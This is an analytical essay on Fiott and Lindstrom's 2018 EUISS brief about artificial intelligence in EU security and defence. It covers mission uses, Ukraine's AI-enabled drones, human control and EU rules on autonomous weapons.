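# Daniel Fiott and Gustav Lindstrom on artificial intelligence and EU security and defence

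## The 2018 brief and the EU policies it addressed

*Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Daniel Fiott and Gustav Lindstrom, is an eight-page policy paper on what AI could mean for the security and defence of the European Union. It was number 10 in that year's series of Briefs from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), and was published on 8 November 2018, according to the EUISS's *Publications* page. In November 2016, the EUISS (2016) had published a short Alert on autonomous systems and AI in warfare, which opened with the Pentagon's plans.

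The EUISS is the EU's think tank on foreign and security policy, based in Paris with a liaison office in Brussels. Its rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014). Member states pay for it in proportion to their national income, the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs or a deputy chairs its board, and a committee of national ambassadors supervises it politically. The director and analysts nevertheless have a formal guarantee of intellectual independence. The brief is therefore not a statement of EU policy, but Fiott and Lindstrom wrote it mainly for officials while working for a body that EU governments fund and oversee.

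In 2018 Fiott was the institute's Security and Defence Editor and Lindstrom its Director. Fiott is now a research professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and a non-resident fellow of the Real Instituto Elcano, a Spanish think tank, according to the author's note in Fiott's *Defence* (2026). Fiott's *Publications List* (2025) concentrates on the defence industry, which may explain why a short paper on AI has a whole section on production, supply chains and equipment databases. Lindstrom left the institute in August 2023 and has headed the secretariat of the Council of the Baltic Sea States in Stockholm since September 2024, according to the CBSS's *Director General* page.

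Fiott and Lindstrom ask how AI could help the EU deal with threats and risks to its security. Their question presupposes that AI can help. They discuss harms mostly in the introduction and in a passage on "unintended consequences" near the end.

Fiott and Lindstrom put four findings on the first page. First, AI would take time to mature, so for the time being it would remain a "strategic enabler" that improves other capabilities, and human operators would stay in control. Second, it could strengthen the EU's missions abroad, but with unintended legal, ethical and operational side effects. Third, its implications were "largely unknown", yet it could help the EU detect, prepare for and protect against threats, and could improve defence production. Fourth, the EU was among the world leaders in academic research on AI but needed to do more to turn basic research into civil and military applications.

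### Defence in a union without an army

The EU has no army because its member states have never agreed to create one. Article 42 of the Treaty on European Union, available on EUR-Lex, allows the Union to act outside its borders to keep the peace, prevent conflict and strengthen international security, but it must use "capabilities provided by the Member States". A common defence would require a unanimous decision by the European Council, where national leaders meet, and the Council has not made one. For EU states that belong to NATO, the alliance remains the foundation of collective defence, as the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), confirms in *Article 42(7) TEU*.

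Even ambitious plans from 2026 keep NATO in that place. In *On a New Defence Architecture in Europe*, Kubilius (2026), the EU's defence commissioner, argued for a European Defence Union and a European Security Council. He wants them to strengthen NATO's European pillar and concedes that they will not come about immediately.

The EU does have a Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP), under which member states send military operations and civilian missions abroad. Bartmann and Jacobs (2026) write in *The Mutual Defence Clause* that it focuses on crisis management outside the EU. Operation Atalanta has fought piracy off the Horn of Africa since December 2008. In Georgia, unarmed civilian monitors patrol near the boundary lines of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Other missions train soldiers in Somalia or advise the Iraqi government on reforming its security services. According to the EEAS's *About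 Missions and Operations* page, the EU has run more than 40 missions and operations since 2003, with 22 under way in 2026 and over 3,500 military and 1,300 civilian staff in the field.

Most of what Fiott and Lindstrom write about CSDP concerns fairly small deployments beyond the EU's borders. Hardly any of it concerns the defence of EU territory, which many readers in 2026 will take "defence" to mean. The EU also has limited power to put AI into its own missions. National ministers in the Council must agree unanimously to launch each one, and member states supply most of the people and equipment, according to the EEAS factsheet *Missions and Operations* (2026). Governments presumably supply the software on that equipment too.

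Member states also buy their own equipment, and the EU has built up several instruments to get them to plan and develop more of it together:

- The European Defence Agency (EDA) helps them plan and develop capabilities, meaning the equipment, people and organisation that a military or civilian task requires.
- The Capability Development Plan (CDP) identifies which capabilities deserve priority.
- Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework for joint projects among states that have made more binding commitments to one another.
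- The European Defence Fund (EDF) has paid for joint defence research and development out of the EU budget since 2021. In 2018 it was still in preparation, and a trial programme, the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, was running ahead of it.

The agency and PESCO each have their own treaty article (45 and 46, respectively), and the unanimity rule has exceptions for both, as the Kyiv-Mohyla Academy's *Legal background for EU CSDP* explains.

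In November 2018, AI was barely part of any of these EU policies. Fiott and Lindstrom reported that the revised CDP treated AI as a priority across domains, that the EDA had begun to hold workshops and produce studies, and that the Commission planned to reserve a small share of the EDF for disruptive technologies. They described other uses of AI only as possibilities, writing that the trial programme's foresight project "could include elements of AI" and that PESCO projects "could eventually focus on AI".

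### What counted as AI

Fiott and Lindstrom define AI as systems that display intelligent behaviour and perform cognitive tasks. These systems analyse their environment, take actions and sometimes learn from experience. An endnote traces the definition to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), however, AI systems analyse their environment and take actions "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve "specific goals". The brief replaces these two phrases with references to cognitive tasks and learning.

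Autonomy is an awkward omission in a paper on defence, since much of the argument over military AI concerns how far a machine may act without a person's approval. Fiott and Lindstrom discuss autonomy later on, so this looks like loose paraphrase and not an attempt to avoid the issue. Still, it would be a mistake to quote the brief's sentence as the EU's definition.

A chart then sorts AI into seven "branches". Four are techniques:

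- Machine learning covers systems that interpret data and act on it, usually for a specific task.
- In reinforcement learning, a system learns to improve its performance from incentives that its programmers have set.
- Artificial neural networks process signals through linked units, on a pattern that the brain inspired.
- Deep learning covers systems that learn from larger amounts of data, independently and, in the chart's description, free of any set task.

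The remaining branches are levels of ability. "Artificial narrow intelligence" performs specific tasks, "artificial general intelligence" transfers knowledge between domains by itself, and "artificial super intelligence" fully surpasses human control and human cognitive intelligence.

The chart is a rough guide to the field. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, so three of the seven branches overlap. Deep learning can also involve set tasks. The European Commission explained it in the same year with the example of a program that learns to classify objects, such as planes, from labelled pictures. The chart's definition of super intelligence includes escape from human control, but researchers disagree about whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves.

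These faults do little damage to the argument, because general and super intelligence hardly appear again. Fiott and Lindstrom mention fears of "post-human systems" in the introduction, and in the conclusion they ask who would be accountable if AI went beyond the limits people had set. Nearly everything in between is about narrow systems, such as software that finds ships in satellite images, predicts which engine part will fail or ranks options for a planner. When they write that AI "could" do something for the EU, they nearly always mean a system built for a single task.

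### A civilian policy

The Commission's definition came from a policy little more than six months old. On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. Fiott and Lindstrom count 25 signatories, which was correct on that day. Romania, Greece and Cyprus joined in May and Croatia in July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so all 28 EU member states at the time had signed before the brief appeared. In the declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), governments agreed to build up Europe's industrial capacity in AI, deal with its effects on jobs and education, and ensure an adequate legal and ethical framework.

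The Commission followed on 25 April with its communication, a policy paper with the same three aims. It acted partly out of fear that Europe would fall behind. It estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. In response, it promised around €1.5 billion for AI over 2018–2020 from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. This was about €500 million a year, an increase of around 70 per cent. The Commission hoped that national governments and companies would make similar efforts and bring the total above €20 billion by the end of 2020.

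The Commission also aimed for at least €500 million of investment through the European Fund for Strategic Investments, which is meant to attract private money. This target covered the development and uptake of AI generally, although Fiott and Lindstrom describe it as an investment in start-ups.

Two new bodies dealt with the ethical questions. One was the High-Level Expert Group on AI, and the other was the European AI Alliance, a forum for companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and others. The Commission wanted draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, and a joint plan with the member states. It published the plan, the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), on 7 December, a month too late for Fiott and Lindstrom to use.

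Defence is almost absent from these policies. The examples in the 19-page communication cover tumour detection, farm animals, weeding machines and car factories. It lists "security" among areas for research funding and mentions the military once, in a remark that the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the OECD had begun to discuss AI, "including in the military domain". The declaration does not mention defence. Its signatories were mostly ministers and officials for digital affairs, the economy, education or research, and no signatory's title names a defence ministry. The regulation that established Horizon 2020 also limited its research funding to civil applications.

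Fiott and Lindstrom asked what this policy meant for defence. They started from the civil side because they expected most progress in AI to come from civilian companies and laboratories, so a policy for those companies would shape what armed forces could later obtain. Few others in Europe were asking the same question. The main exception among the EU institutions in 2018 was the European Parliament, which passed a resolution on autonomous weapons that September. A year later the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, still found too little European thinking about AI and the military. Its paper *Not smart enough* described Germany as treating AI purely as an economic and societal issue.

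### The evidence behind the brief

Fiott and Lindstrom ran no experiments and report no interviews. Their sources are in 27 endnotes. Eleven cite official documents or websites, mostly from EU bodies and some more than once. Ten cite newspapers, magazines and specialist news sites, including *The Economist*, *Newsweek* and *Defense One*. One cites a think-tank commentary, two cite databases (of journal articles and of patents) and three only explain a term. None cites a technical paper on AI. Their only substantial data is a count of AI journal articles by country, which they call a limited guide to investment.

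The rest of the brief illustrates uses of AI. Some of the examples were real in 2018, such as the EU Satellite Centre's automatic ship detection. Most are things AI might do one day, and the brief doesn't estimate cost, error rate or time saved for any of them. A chart matches nine kinds of CSDP task with seven uses of AI and cites Scopus, the database of journal articles, as its source. Scopus data can be used to count papers that mention AI, but not to judge whether AI would help to separate two armies. The citation may have been carried over by mistake from the publication count. Fiott and Lindstrom give no method for the matches, which are probably their own judgement.

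Fiott and Lindstrom claim more in the brief's conclusion than in its introduction. They begin by promising policymakers "a few analytical pointers" and end by writing that the brief "has provided evidence" that AI could help the EU act faster and more effectively. The brief's examples make this plausible, but evidence would have to come from trials in actual missions, and the brief describes none.

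## AI as a strategic enabler and its uses in EU missions

Fiott and Lindstrom describe AI as a "strategic enabler", something that improves other capabilities, such as surveillance or logistics, rather than a capability in itself. They write that people easily mistake it for a stand-alone technology, so they prefer phrases such as "AI-enabled cyber-defence", with similar ones for supply chains and robots. In each phrase the noun is something armed forces already have or do, and AI only modifies it. Naming the capability is a good habit for planners, because a ministry can order a faster way to spot intruders on a network and then check whether it got one, which it could not do with a quantity of AI.

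Fiott and Lindstrom add that AI differs from other enablers, such as fuel or electricity, because it brings a "fundamental paradigm shift" in how people make decisions in conflict. This is consistent with calling AI an enabler. AI does nothing without a camera, a ship or a headquarters, but it can change how these are used, just as radio was useless without armies but changed how generals commanded them.

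Israel's air defence illustrates both claims. In *The Fog of AI War* (2026), Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes how integrated command systems now select which American or Israeli system will intercept each incoming missile, so that the defenders don't waste interceptors. The interceptors would exist without the software, but it makes a choice that officers would otherwise make.

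Still, the contrast with fuel shows a limit of the label "enabler". More fuel extends a truck's range without changing what the truck is, but AI that takes over part of a decision may turn the thing it "enables" into something different. One way to check is to imagine removing the AI. If people could still do the job, only more slowly or with more staff, AI is an enabler in the ordinary sense. If the system could no longer do what its owners bought it for, AI is part of the capability, and calling it an enabler hides that.

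The brief also uses "enabler" in a second sense. In the main text, the word describes what AI is, but on the first page Fiott and Lindstrom write that AI "will remain a strategic enabler for the time being", which makes this a phase that will end once the technology matures. They never explain what AI would be after that, though presumably they mean autonomous systems that count as capabilities in their own right. The EU's defence white paper of March 2025 has since made "AI, Quantum, Cyber & Electronic Warfare" one of seven priority areas, according to *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Clapp, 2025).

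### Detection, preparation and protection

Fiott and Lindstrom sort the uses of AI in CSDP missions into three groups. The first is detection, where AI could let the EU watch larger areas without hiring more people. Software could search news, social media and other open sources for signs that a country is becoming fragile. Its users would be the conflict-prevention staff of the EU's diplomatic service and the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, which joins the EU's civilian and military intelligence analysts. Fiott and Lindstrom hope this would narrow the gap between noticing a crisis and acting on it.

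A naval operation such as Atalanta could use AI to combine satellite images, drone footage and other sensor data to pick out ships that behave oddly. Aid workers could use it to locate water and good delivery routes when choosing sites for refugee camps. Border missions could use facial recognition in customs checks, provided they protect privacy and keep data secure.

Preparation covers planning, training and logistics. It includes the brief's most ambitious idea, which is software that would rank policy options. People would program the criteria in advance, such as cost, staff, equipment, the effect on local communities and, "in the extreme", likely casualties. Planners could use the results when they draft the concepts and operational plans for a deployment. The ambassadors on the Political and Security Committee, who oversee missions, would get a fuller picture of the crisis.

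In training, AI could imitate a particular adversary based on its past actions and doctrine, although Fiott and Lindstrom doubt that it could reproduce the surprise of a terrorist attack. The one concrete result they cite is from 2016, when an AI running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, beat a fighter pilot in a simulator. Because a simulated dogfight has fixed rules and a clear winner, this is weak evidence that AI could help train people to handle a political crisis.

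The logistics examples are more modest and more convincing. Sensors could detect that an engine was about to fail and prompt the supplier to ship a part in advance. AI could also help planners track inventory and find safe bases, landing strips and evacuation routes. Partly autonomous vehicles could carry supplies, and automated sentries could guard the routes. Fiott and Lindstrom also discuss protecting convoys, noting that aid workers and diplomats use the same roads.

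Protection, the third group, mixes very different things:

- Cyber-defence software could analyse traffic on EU networks and flag unusual or unauthorised behaviour.
- Other software could expose fake images, video and audio aimed at a mission.
- Swarms of drones could show troops what is happening around them, especially in crowded cities.
- Autonomous or nearly autonomous vehicles could rescue and evacuate people while a mission separates hostile forces.
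- AI could help soldiers tell fighters from civilians when the fighters hide among them or take hostages.
- Loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target, could support troops in hostile territory or after a terrorist attack.

Fiott and Lindstrom cite Mali to show that EU staff face such dangers. The EU's training mission there deployed its quick reaction force after the June 2017 attack on a leisure centre near Bamako. The example shows that staff need protection, but not that loitering munitions would have provided it.

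AI could also help manufacturers and planners before a mission begins. Manufacturers could use it to model how a prototype would perform and what it would cost to maintain, and to predict a material's strength and blast resistance. Robots and 3D printing could make up for a shortage of skilled workers, and software could search for components while taking security of supply into account. EU planners keep several databases and catalogues of what member states' forces own and lack. AI could help them find duplication and estimate the running costs of listed equipment. This is one of the easiest ideas in the brief to try, since the records already exist and an error would waste planners' time rather than endanger lives. However, software cannot find duplication that governments have not reported.

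### A chart of missions and applications

One chart sets nine mission tasks against seven applications of AI. The tasks are preventing conflicts, rebuilding after them, keeping hostile forces apart, building up local institutions, rescuing and evacuating people, disarming fighters, watching borders, fighting piracy, and fighting terrorism. The applications are managing data, giving a picture of the situation, training staff, supplying and maintaining equipment, protecting personnel, surveillance, and predicting behaviour. No method is stated for any of the 63 resulting combinations.

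The chart is useful as a list of questions to ask about a mission but has little value as a ranking, because the same application can be easy in one row and nearly impossible in another. "Behavioural prediction" in counter-piracy might mean flagging a boat that has left its usual route, and analysts have plenty of ordinary routes to compare it with. In conflict prevention it might mean forecasting a coup. A defensible rating would need at least an estimate of how much relevant data exists, how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could check the answer in time.

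None of the seven columns is for weapons, although Fiott and Lindstrom propose loitering munitions in the text. The munitions would have to go, awkwardly, under "personnel protection".

### Ships, wars and weapons

The idea of AI as an enabler fits automatic ship detection best. The EU Satellite Centre (SatCen), an agency near Madrid that analyses satellite images for the EU and its member states, was already using it in 2018. The brief reproduces an image in which software has found ships and measured their length in metres. The task is narrow, and people can check the result by looking at the same image or by using the position and dimensions that many ships broadcast by radio. Analysts could still find ships without the software, but they would cover less sea.

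SatCen has gone well beyond this. It set up an "AI Factory" in 2024 and in 2025 shifted from basic object detection towards software that interprets the general content of images and documents, according to SatCen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The software can, for example, search for images that resemble an aircraft hangar. The agency delivered a record 6,384 products in 2025, of which 1,211 went to EU missions and operations. Operation Irini in the Mediterranean received 1,025 of those and Atalanta 81, about 60 per cent more than Atalanta received in 2024.

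These figures show that missions want satellite analysis. They do not separate the products that relied on AI from the rest, so we cannot tell how much of the growth is due to AI. AI has not removed SatCen's need to hire either. The agency ran 56 selection procedures in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022, partly because of staff turnover, and it expects to need more people.

Predicting conflict is much harder. Fiott and Lindstrom call the causes and characteristics of conflict "largely multifaceted and unpredictable". When discussing how to rank policy options, they also concede that prediction is easier with past data than where data is scarce. The EU has only 40-odd missions to learn from, and they range from warships to legal advisers, so there is very little data on what drives casualties or costs.

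Rare events create a further problem, because even accurate software can raise more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose software examines 1,000 cases, each covering one country for one month, and war breaks out in ten. If it catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of the 990 peaceful cases, it will produce nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Officials would soon learn to ignore it. They would also struggle to judge its accuracy fairly, because a warning that led to successful mediation would look like a false alarm.

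AI can still help here with smaller tasks. If software finds 30 local reports of militia recruitment, an analyst can read and judge them, which isn't possible with only a 70 per cent chance of war. Progress towards the larger goal seems slow, since in 2025 SatCen's research was still "laying the groundwork" for future early warning.

Loitering munitions are the hardest case for the concept of AI as a strategic enabler, because the AI can be part of the weapon. A briefing paper from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) distinguishes between AI that armed forces integrate into weapon systems and AI that facilitates the use of weapons. Software that recognises a vehicle and steers a warhead into it belongs to the first group, while software that predicts when a launcher needs repair belongs to the second.

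The American LUCAS attack drone, which US forces first used in combat in February 2026, during the war with Iran, illustrates this difference. It uses vision-based object recognition instead of fixed satellite coordinates. According to Csernatoni, this makes it more precise and less harmful to civilians than the Iranian Shahed drone on which it is based. Without the recognition software, LUCAS would simply fly to a point on a map. The software determines what the warhead hits, which raises questions of human control that do not arise when software measures a ship, although "AI-enabled drone" would still fit the brief's wording.

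### A forecast without a date

Fiott and Lindstrom predict that AI-enabled platforms "will take time to mature", and in the conclusion they add that AI will work alongside humans "for quite some time" before it becomes substantially autonomous. They give no dates and do not define maturity, so these forecasts can hardly turn out false and don't help a planner decide whether to buy now or wait ten years.

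The forecast already looked too slow the following year. In June 2019 the EUISS and the Estonian and Finnish governments gathered about 70 experts in Brussels to discuss "what kind of strategic enabler" AI was. According to the EUISS's report on the conference, panellists agreed that AI was already changing how people planned for conflict and deterrence, because armed forces and industry were using it. They also thought that people still had to analyse the data it collected.

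Clapp calls the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the first international conflict in which both sides have developed and deployed AI for military purposes, and lists satellite and map intelligence, unmanned systems, training and cyber warfare among the uses. All four appear in the 2018 brief as possibilities.

Drones have changed most visibly. An operator normally steers a drone over a radio link, and the enemy tries to jam both the link and the satellite navigation. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) that onboard AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their route under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, writes that both armies in the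 war now field drones that recognise targets and guide themselves to them. McAuliffe adds that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks it is plausible that hundreds or thousands of them will be on one within a few years.

Some reports go further, such as one on Ukrainian forces by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian-language broadcaster, with a headline about finding and striking targets "without an operator". The user they quote makes a slightly more modest claim, that the software detects a target a kilometre away, perhaps before the person does, and aims at it with a small square. That fits McAuliffe's account of drones that handle the last stretch of an attack, but it does not show that drones decide for themselves what to attack.

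The forecast was half right. Fiott and Lindstrom correctly expected human operators to stay, and AI in Ukraine is still not mature in the sense of working without people. But if maturity means regular use in combat with a real effect, AI reached it within a few years of the brief. Csernatoni writes, without giving a figure, that AI retrained on classified battlefield data has raised the rate at which Ukrainian drones engage targets. AI also lets drones hit targets that jamming would otherwise make them miss.

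In June 2026, a senior Ukrainian official expected AI systems to join into unified networks that speed up battlefield decisions in the coming years, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). By October, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, as Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Both predictions come from officials of a country at war, who have reasons to stress urgency.

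European forces outside Ukraine have moved more slowly. The law firm CMS, in *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), says military AI sounded futuristic not long ago but is now a practical question for governments. Britain, which has left the EU since the brief appeared, is building Asgard, a network that links sensors, decision tools and weapons, according to the trade site Inside Telecom. But the Dutch institute Clingendael argued in *ReArm Europe* (2025) that the EU's rearmament plan lacked a viable short-term strategy for military AI and that most of the new equipment might arrive only after 2030. It proposed using AI to improve the equipment that forces already have or will soon get, which applies the strategic-enabler idea as a way to save time.

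How soon military AI matures may depend on how armed forces use it as well as on the technology itself. Clapp recalls that armies introduced tanks in the First World War but realised their full potential only in the Second, with new ways of using them. An EU mission could likewise gain little from excellent software if its planning procedures stayed the same.

One of the reasons behind the forecast is now completely out of date. Fiott and Lindstrom wrote that AI could read data but was limited in interpreting it, leaving "still a gap between reading and reasoning". That was a fair description in 2018. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants'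 time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

AI can reason, so the case for keeping human analysts has to rest on other grounds. Conflict prediction is limited by a lack of data, which better reasoning does not fix. In weapons, the obstacles are reliability when an enemy is trying to deceive the system and responsibility for the result.

General models also complicate the brief's picture of AI as a set of separate tools, with one system for ships, another for spare parts and another for fake videos. Csernatoni notes in *The Fog of AI War* that the United States reportedly used large language models in the 2026 war with Iran to process satellite images, assess signals intelligence and run battle simulations. In that respect AI has become more like electricity than Fiott and Lindstrom allowed, since one supply has many uses and a fault in it could affect all of them.

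### Csernatoni's objection to "military AI"

Csernatoni's more basic complaint is that people use "military AI" loosely and tie it to visions of disruption. The phrase covers both a parts-ordering system and an attack drone, so the success of one can make the other seem more credible. In *Weaponizing Innovation?* (2023), Csernatoni warned that routinely bringing AI-driven solutions into EU security and defence legitimises a "militaristic imaginary of innovation", a shared picture of the future that shapes what people do now. Csernatoni argues that this picture may not fit the responsible and human-centric AI that the EU promotes.

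Officials hear that AI will transform war, conclude that they must not be left out, and fund it. The funding then looks like proof that the transformation was coming anyway. Csernatoni and Martins (2024), in *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence*, therefore ask what effects the claim of disruption has, as well as whether it is true. The essays in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), to which Csernatoni contributed, also describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in security and defence.

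This criticism applies to some parts of the brief but not others. Fiott and Lindstrom call AI's implications "largely unknown", and they insist on "AI-enabled cyber-defence" over plain "AI", which is close to the precision that Csernatoni asks for. Yet they also write of AI's "game-changing attributes" and ask whether the EU can "really afford to miss out on the so-called 'AI revolution'". They keep some distance with "so-called", but the question implies that the EU cannot.

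According to a short EUISS summary, Fiott later spoke at a webinar on AI and defence organised by the EU Military Staff and the Sofia Security Forum. He concentrated on the hype around emerging defence technologies, then turned to what AI might do in the near and medium term.

The war in Ukraine limits this objection, since drones there have hit their targets despite jamming. Csernatoni accepts this, and *The Fog of AI War* credits AI with saving lives. The objection is stronger against general claims, such as that AI will make the EU "faster" or more "decisive", than against specific systems that someone has tried. By that measure, the ship detector is the strongest example in the brief, and the ranking of policy options by likely casualties is among the weakest.

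## Human control, law and accountability

Fiott and Lindstrom warn in their introduction that AI-enabled weapons without human oversight might act indiscriminately and violate international norms on the conduct of war, particularly since someone might compromise the system. They add that such weapons are unlikely to respect human dignity.

Better technology could address some of these concerns but not all. Under the law of war, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target. A weapon that reliably told soldiers from civilians would largely address that concern, and good security would make hacking harder. The objection based on dignity would remain, which is that a machine should not kill a person because they match a pattern, however accurate the match. People who hold this view will want to ban some weapons, even if those concerned only with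 accuracy would settle for more testing. Fiott and Lindstrom do not choose between these positions. They also report the opposing argument that software could improve decisions people otherwise make in confusion and under great emotional strain.

Near the end of the brief, Fiott and Lindstrom return to law and ethics and write that "the issue of accountability would emerge" if AI systems went beyond the limits people had set. That condition is too narrow. Software that mistakes a fishing boat for a pirate vessel may be working within its limits, since every such system has an error rate. Someone must still answer for what the navy does next. In an EU mission, that could be the manufacturer, the officer who relied on the software, the government that supplied it or the Council that launched the mission. The brief does not discuss how to divide responsibility among them.

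Fiott and Lindstrom note that facial recognition in civilian missions raises ethical questions even where nobody is armed. A traveller wrongly matched to a watch list would usually not be an EU citizen and might struggle to find anyone to complain to. Local police whom the EU trains and equips may also keep the cameras after the mission has left.

Finally, Fiott and Lindstrom warn that AI-enhanced systems may spread to non-state actors, but they propose no remedy. This spread is hard to prevent if, as they believe, most progress comes from civilian companies, because a militia can buy or download much of what those companies release.

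### A forecast in place of a rule

Fiott and Lindstrom write that human operators "will continue to exert control" for now, which is a forecast of what the technology will allow. A rule on human control would begin to matter once machines no longer need human operators, and the forecast does not establish what control a government should require then.

Fiott and Lindstrom do cite a rule that others had proposed. On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for an EU common position on lethal autonomous weapons. According to its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the position should ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems", above all the selection and attack of targets. Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, also quotes the words "including during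 deployment", so control at the design stage would not be enough. Parliament also wanted negotiations on a binding international ban, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted in *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. Two days before the vote Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, had made a similar point about human control to Parliament, according to the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*.

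The resolution was not binding. The scope of its ban also depends largely on the word "meaningful", because Parliament defined lethal autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control. A weapon therefore falls outside the ban if its maker can show that the control is meaningful.

On the brief's second page, Fiott and Lindstrom quote Parliament's demand. On the sixth, they suggest that a mission separating hostile forces could use autonomous systems for rescue and evacuation, with the person "out-of-the-loop". A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop takes no part once the system is running.

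The two passages are technically compatible, because Parliament was talking about weapons and a self-driving ambulance is not a weapon. But a rescue vehicle between two armies may have to judge whether the people running towards it are wounded or attacking, and if it carries a gun, Parliament's demand applies in full. Fiott and Lindstrom do not say whether it would be armed. In the next sentence they discuss loitering munitions, which are weapons, without stating who would approve a strike.

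Fiott and Lindstrom could reasonably raise legal questions and leave the answers to lawmakers, because theirs is a short paper that maps possible uses. An EU institute could hardly have settled in 2018 what governments had been unable to settle among themselves. This excuses the lack of a worked-out rule, but it is a less convincing excuse for not saying who decides in the case of loitering munitions, which would have taken half a sentence.

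Panellists at the institute's conference in Brussels the following June went further, saying that humans "should remain in the loop" to ensure responsible use and accountability, according to the EUISS's report. They wanted users to have proper training and thought that many of the EU's guidelines for trustworthy civilian AI could also apply to armed forces. They also worried that developers outside Europe might not build in ethical safeguards, which would matter if European forces imported their systems.

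The word "should" makes this a norm, but a summary of a panel discussion does not commit any government to it. The report also does not define "in the loop". Taken strictly, the phrase means that a person must approve every action, which would rule out the self-driving rescue vehicles in the brief and some missile defences that navies already use. The panellists may have meant something looser.

### Approving what the software suggests

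Keeping a person in the loop may not be enough to ensure human control. A decision-support system only analyses data or ranks options, and a human makes the formal decision, but the software may already have determined which facts that person saw, which options were listed and which was ranked first.

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, examine this problem in decisions to go to war. They describe AI working at several levels. It can spot vehicles in an image, as a junior analyst would, or find patterns in enemy movements and communications. At the highest level, it can set out likely scenarios and recommend what to do. Political leaders still decide, but they may rely heavily on recommendations drawn from patterns that the software found by itself.

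Müller and colleagues compare AI advice with encryption. Users of encryption know they want secrecy, and they can discover that it has failed when the enemy acts on a message. Leaders who ask AI for "the right advice" have no such test. If they launch a pre-emptive strike because software classified troop movements as preparations for an attack, they can never establish whether the attack would have come.

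The brief's proposal to rank policy options, with likely casualties as one criterion, has the same problem. In an invented case, the EU must evacuate aid workers from a city. The software estimates that an airlift would kill two EU staff and 15 local civilians, because troops would have to fight for the airport, while a road convoy would kill six staff and four civilians. The airlift ranks first if the programmed criterion is casualties among EU staff (two against six), but the convoy ranks first if it is all casualties (ten against 17). In both cases the ambassadors could approve the top option and there would be a person in the loop, but whoever wrote the criterion would have made the choice.

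Adding cost to the ranking makes this worse, because someone, quite possibly a contractor, has to decide how many euros a life is worth in the combined score. Afterwards, planners could compare the forecast for the airlift with the actual number of deaths, but they would never learn how many people would have died if they had used the convoy instead.

Human staff officers also have biases, and they already estimate casualties. A written criterion is at least easier to inspect than a general's intuition. The objection therefore shows that a signature at the end is poor evidence of control, but not that the EU should keep software out of planning. Better evidence of control would be that the ambassadors had seen the criteria and the range of uncertainty, and that planners had drafted their own options before looking at the ranking.

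Much of this is work for people whom Müller and colleagues call integrators, specialists who fit a system into an organisation and make sure its users understand what it shows them. They give the example of senior American officials who discussed an impending operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but a phone number had been stored wrongly, and Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have caught the risk. They make a conceptual argument supported by historical cases, so they identify a danger but do not establish how often leaders give in to it.

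### What EU law settled

The EU has since adopted one binding rule on autonomous weapons, which concerns funding. When Fiott and Lindstrom wrote, projects in the EU's trial programme for defence research had to pass an "ethical, legal and societal review". The Commission's proposal for the European Defence Fund (EDF) mentioned weapons without human control only in its preamble. Members of the European Parliament wanted the proposal to go further. A 2018 press release from the Greens/EFA group, *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots*, includes the demand that no EDF money go into such weapons.

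They got a version of it in Article 10(6) of the regulation of April 2021, which bars the European Defence Fund from paying to develop "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control". This means control "over selection and engagement decisions", and the funding ban covers only weapons "carrying out strikes against humans". Turek (2024) analyses the provision in *The European Defence Fund*, written for Article 36, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons.

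Each part of that wording narrows the rule:

- A weapon passes if meaningful control is possible. The text does not require anyone to exercise it.
- A weapon that attacks only equipment seems to pass too, and the text does not settle what happens when there are people inside the tank or ship.
- The Fund may still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".
- Member states remain free to develop the same weapons with their own money.

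Parliament's first draft was stricter. It covered weapons "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets. It did not include the phrase "the possibility for" and was not limited to strikes against humans. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defines 24 terms, including "disruptive technology for defence" but not meaningful human control. The Fund ends in December 2027, so its successor will need its own rule.

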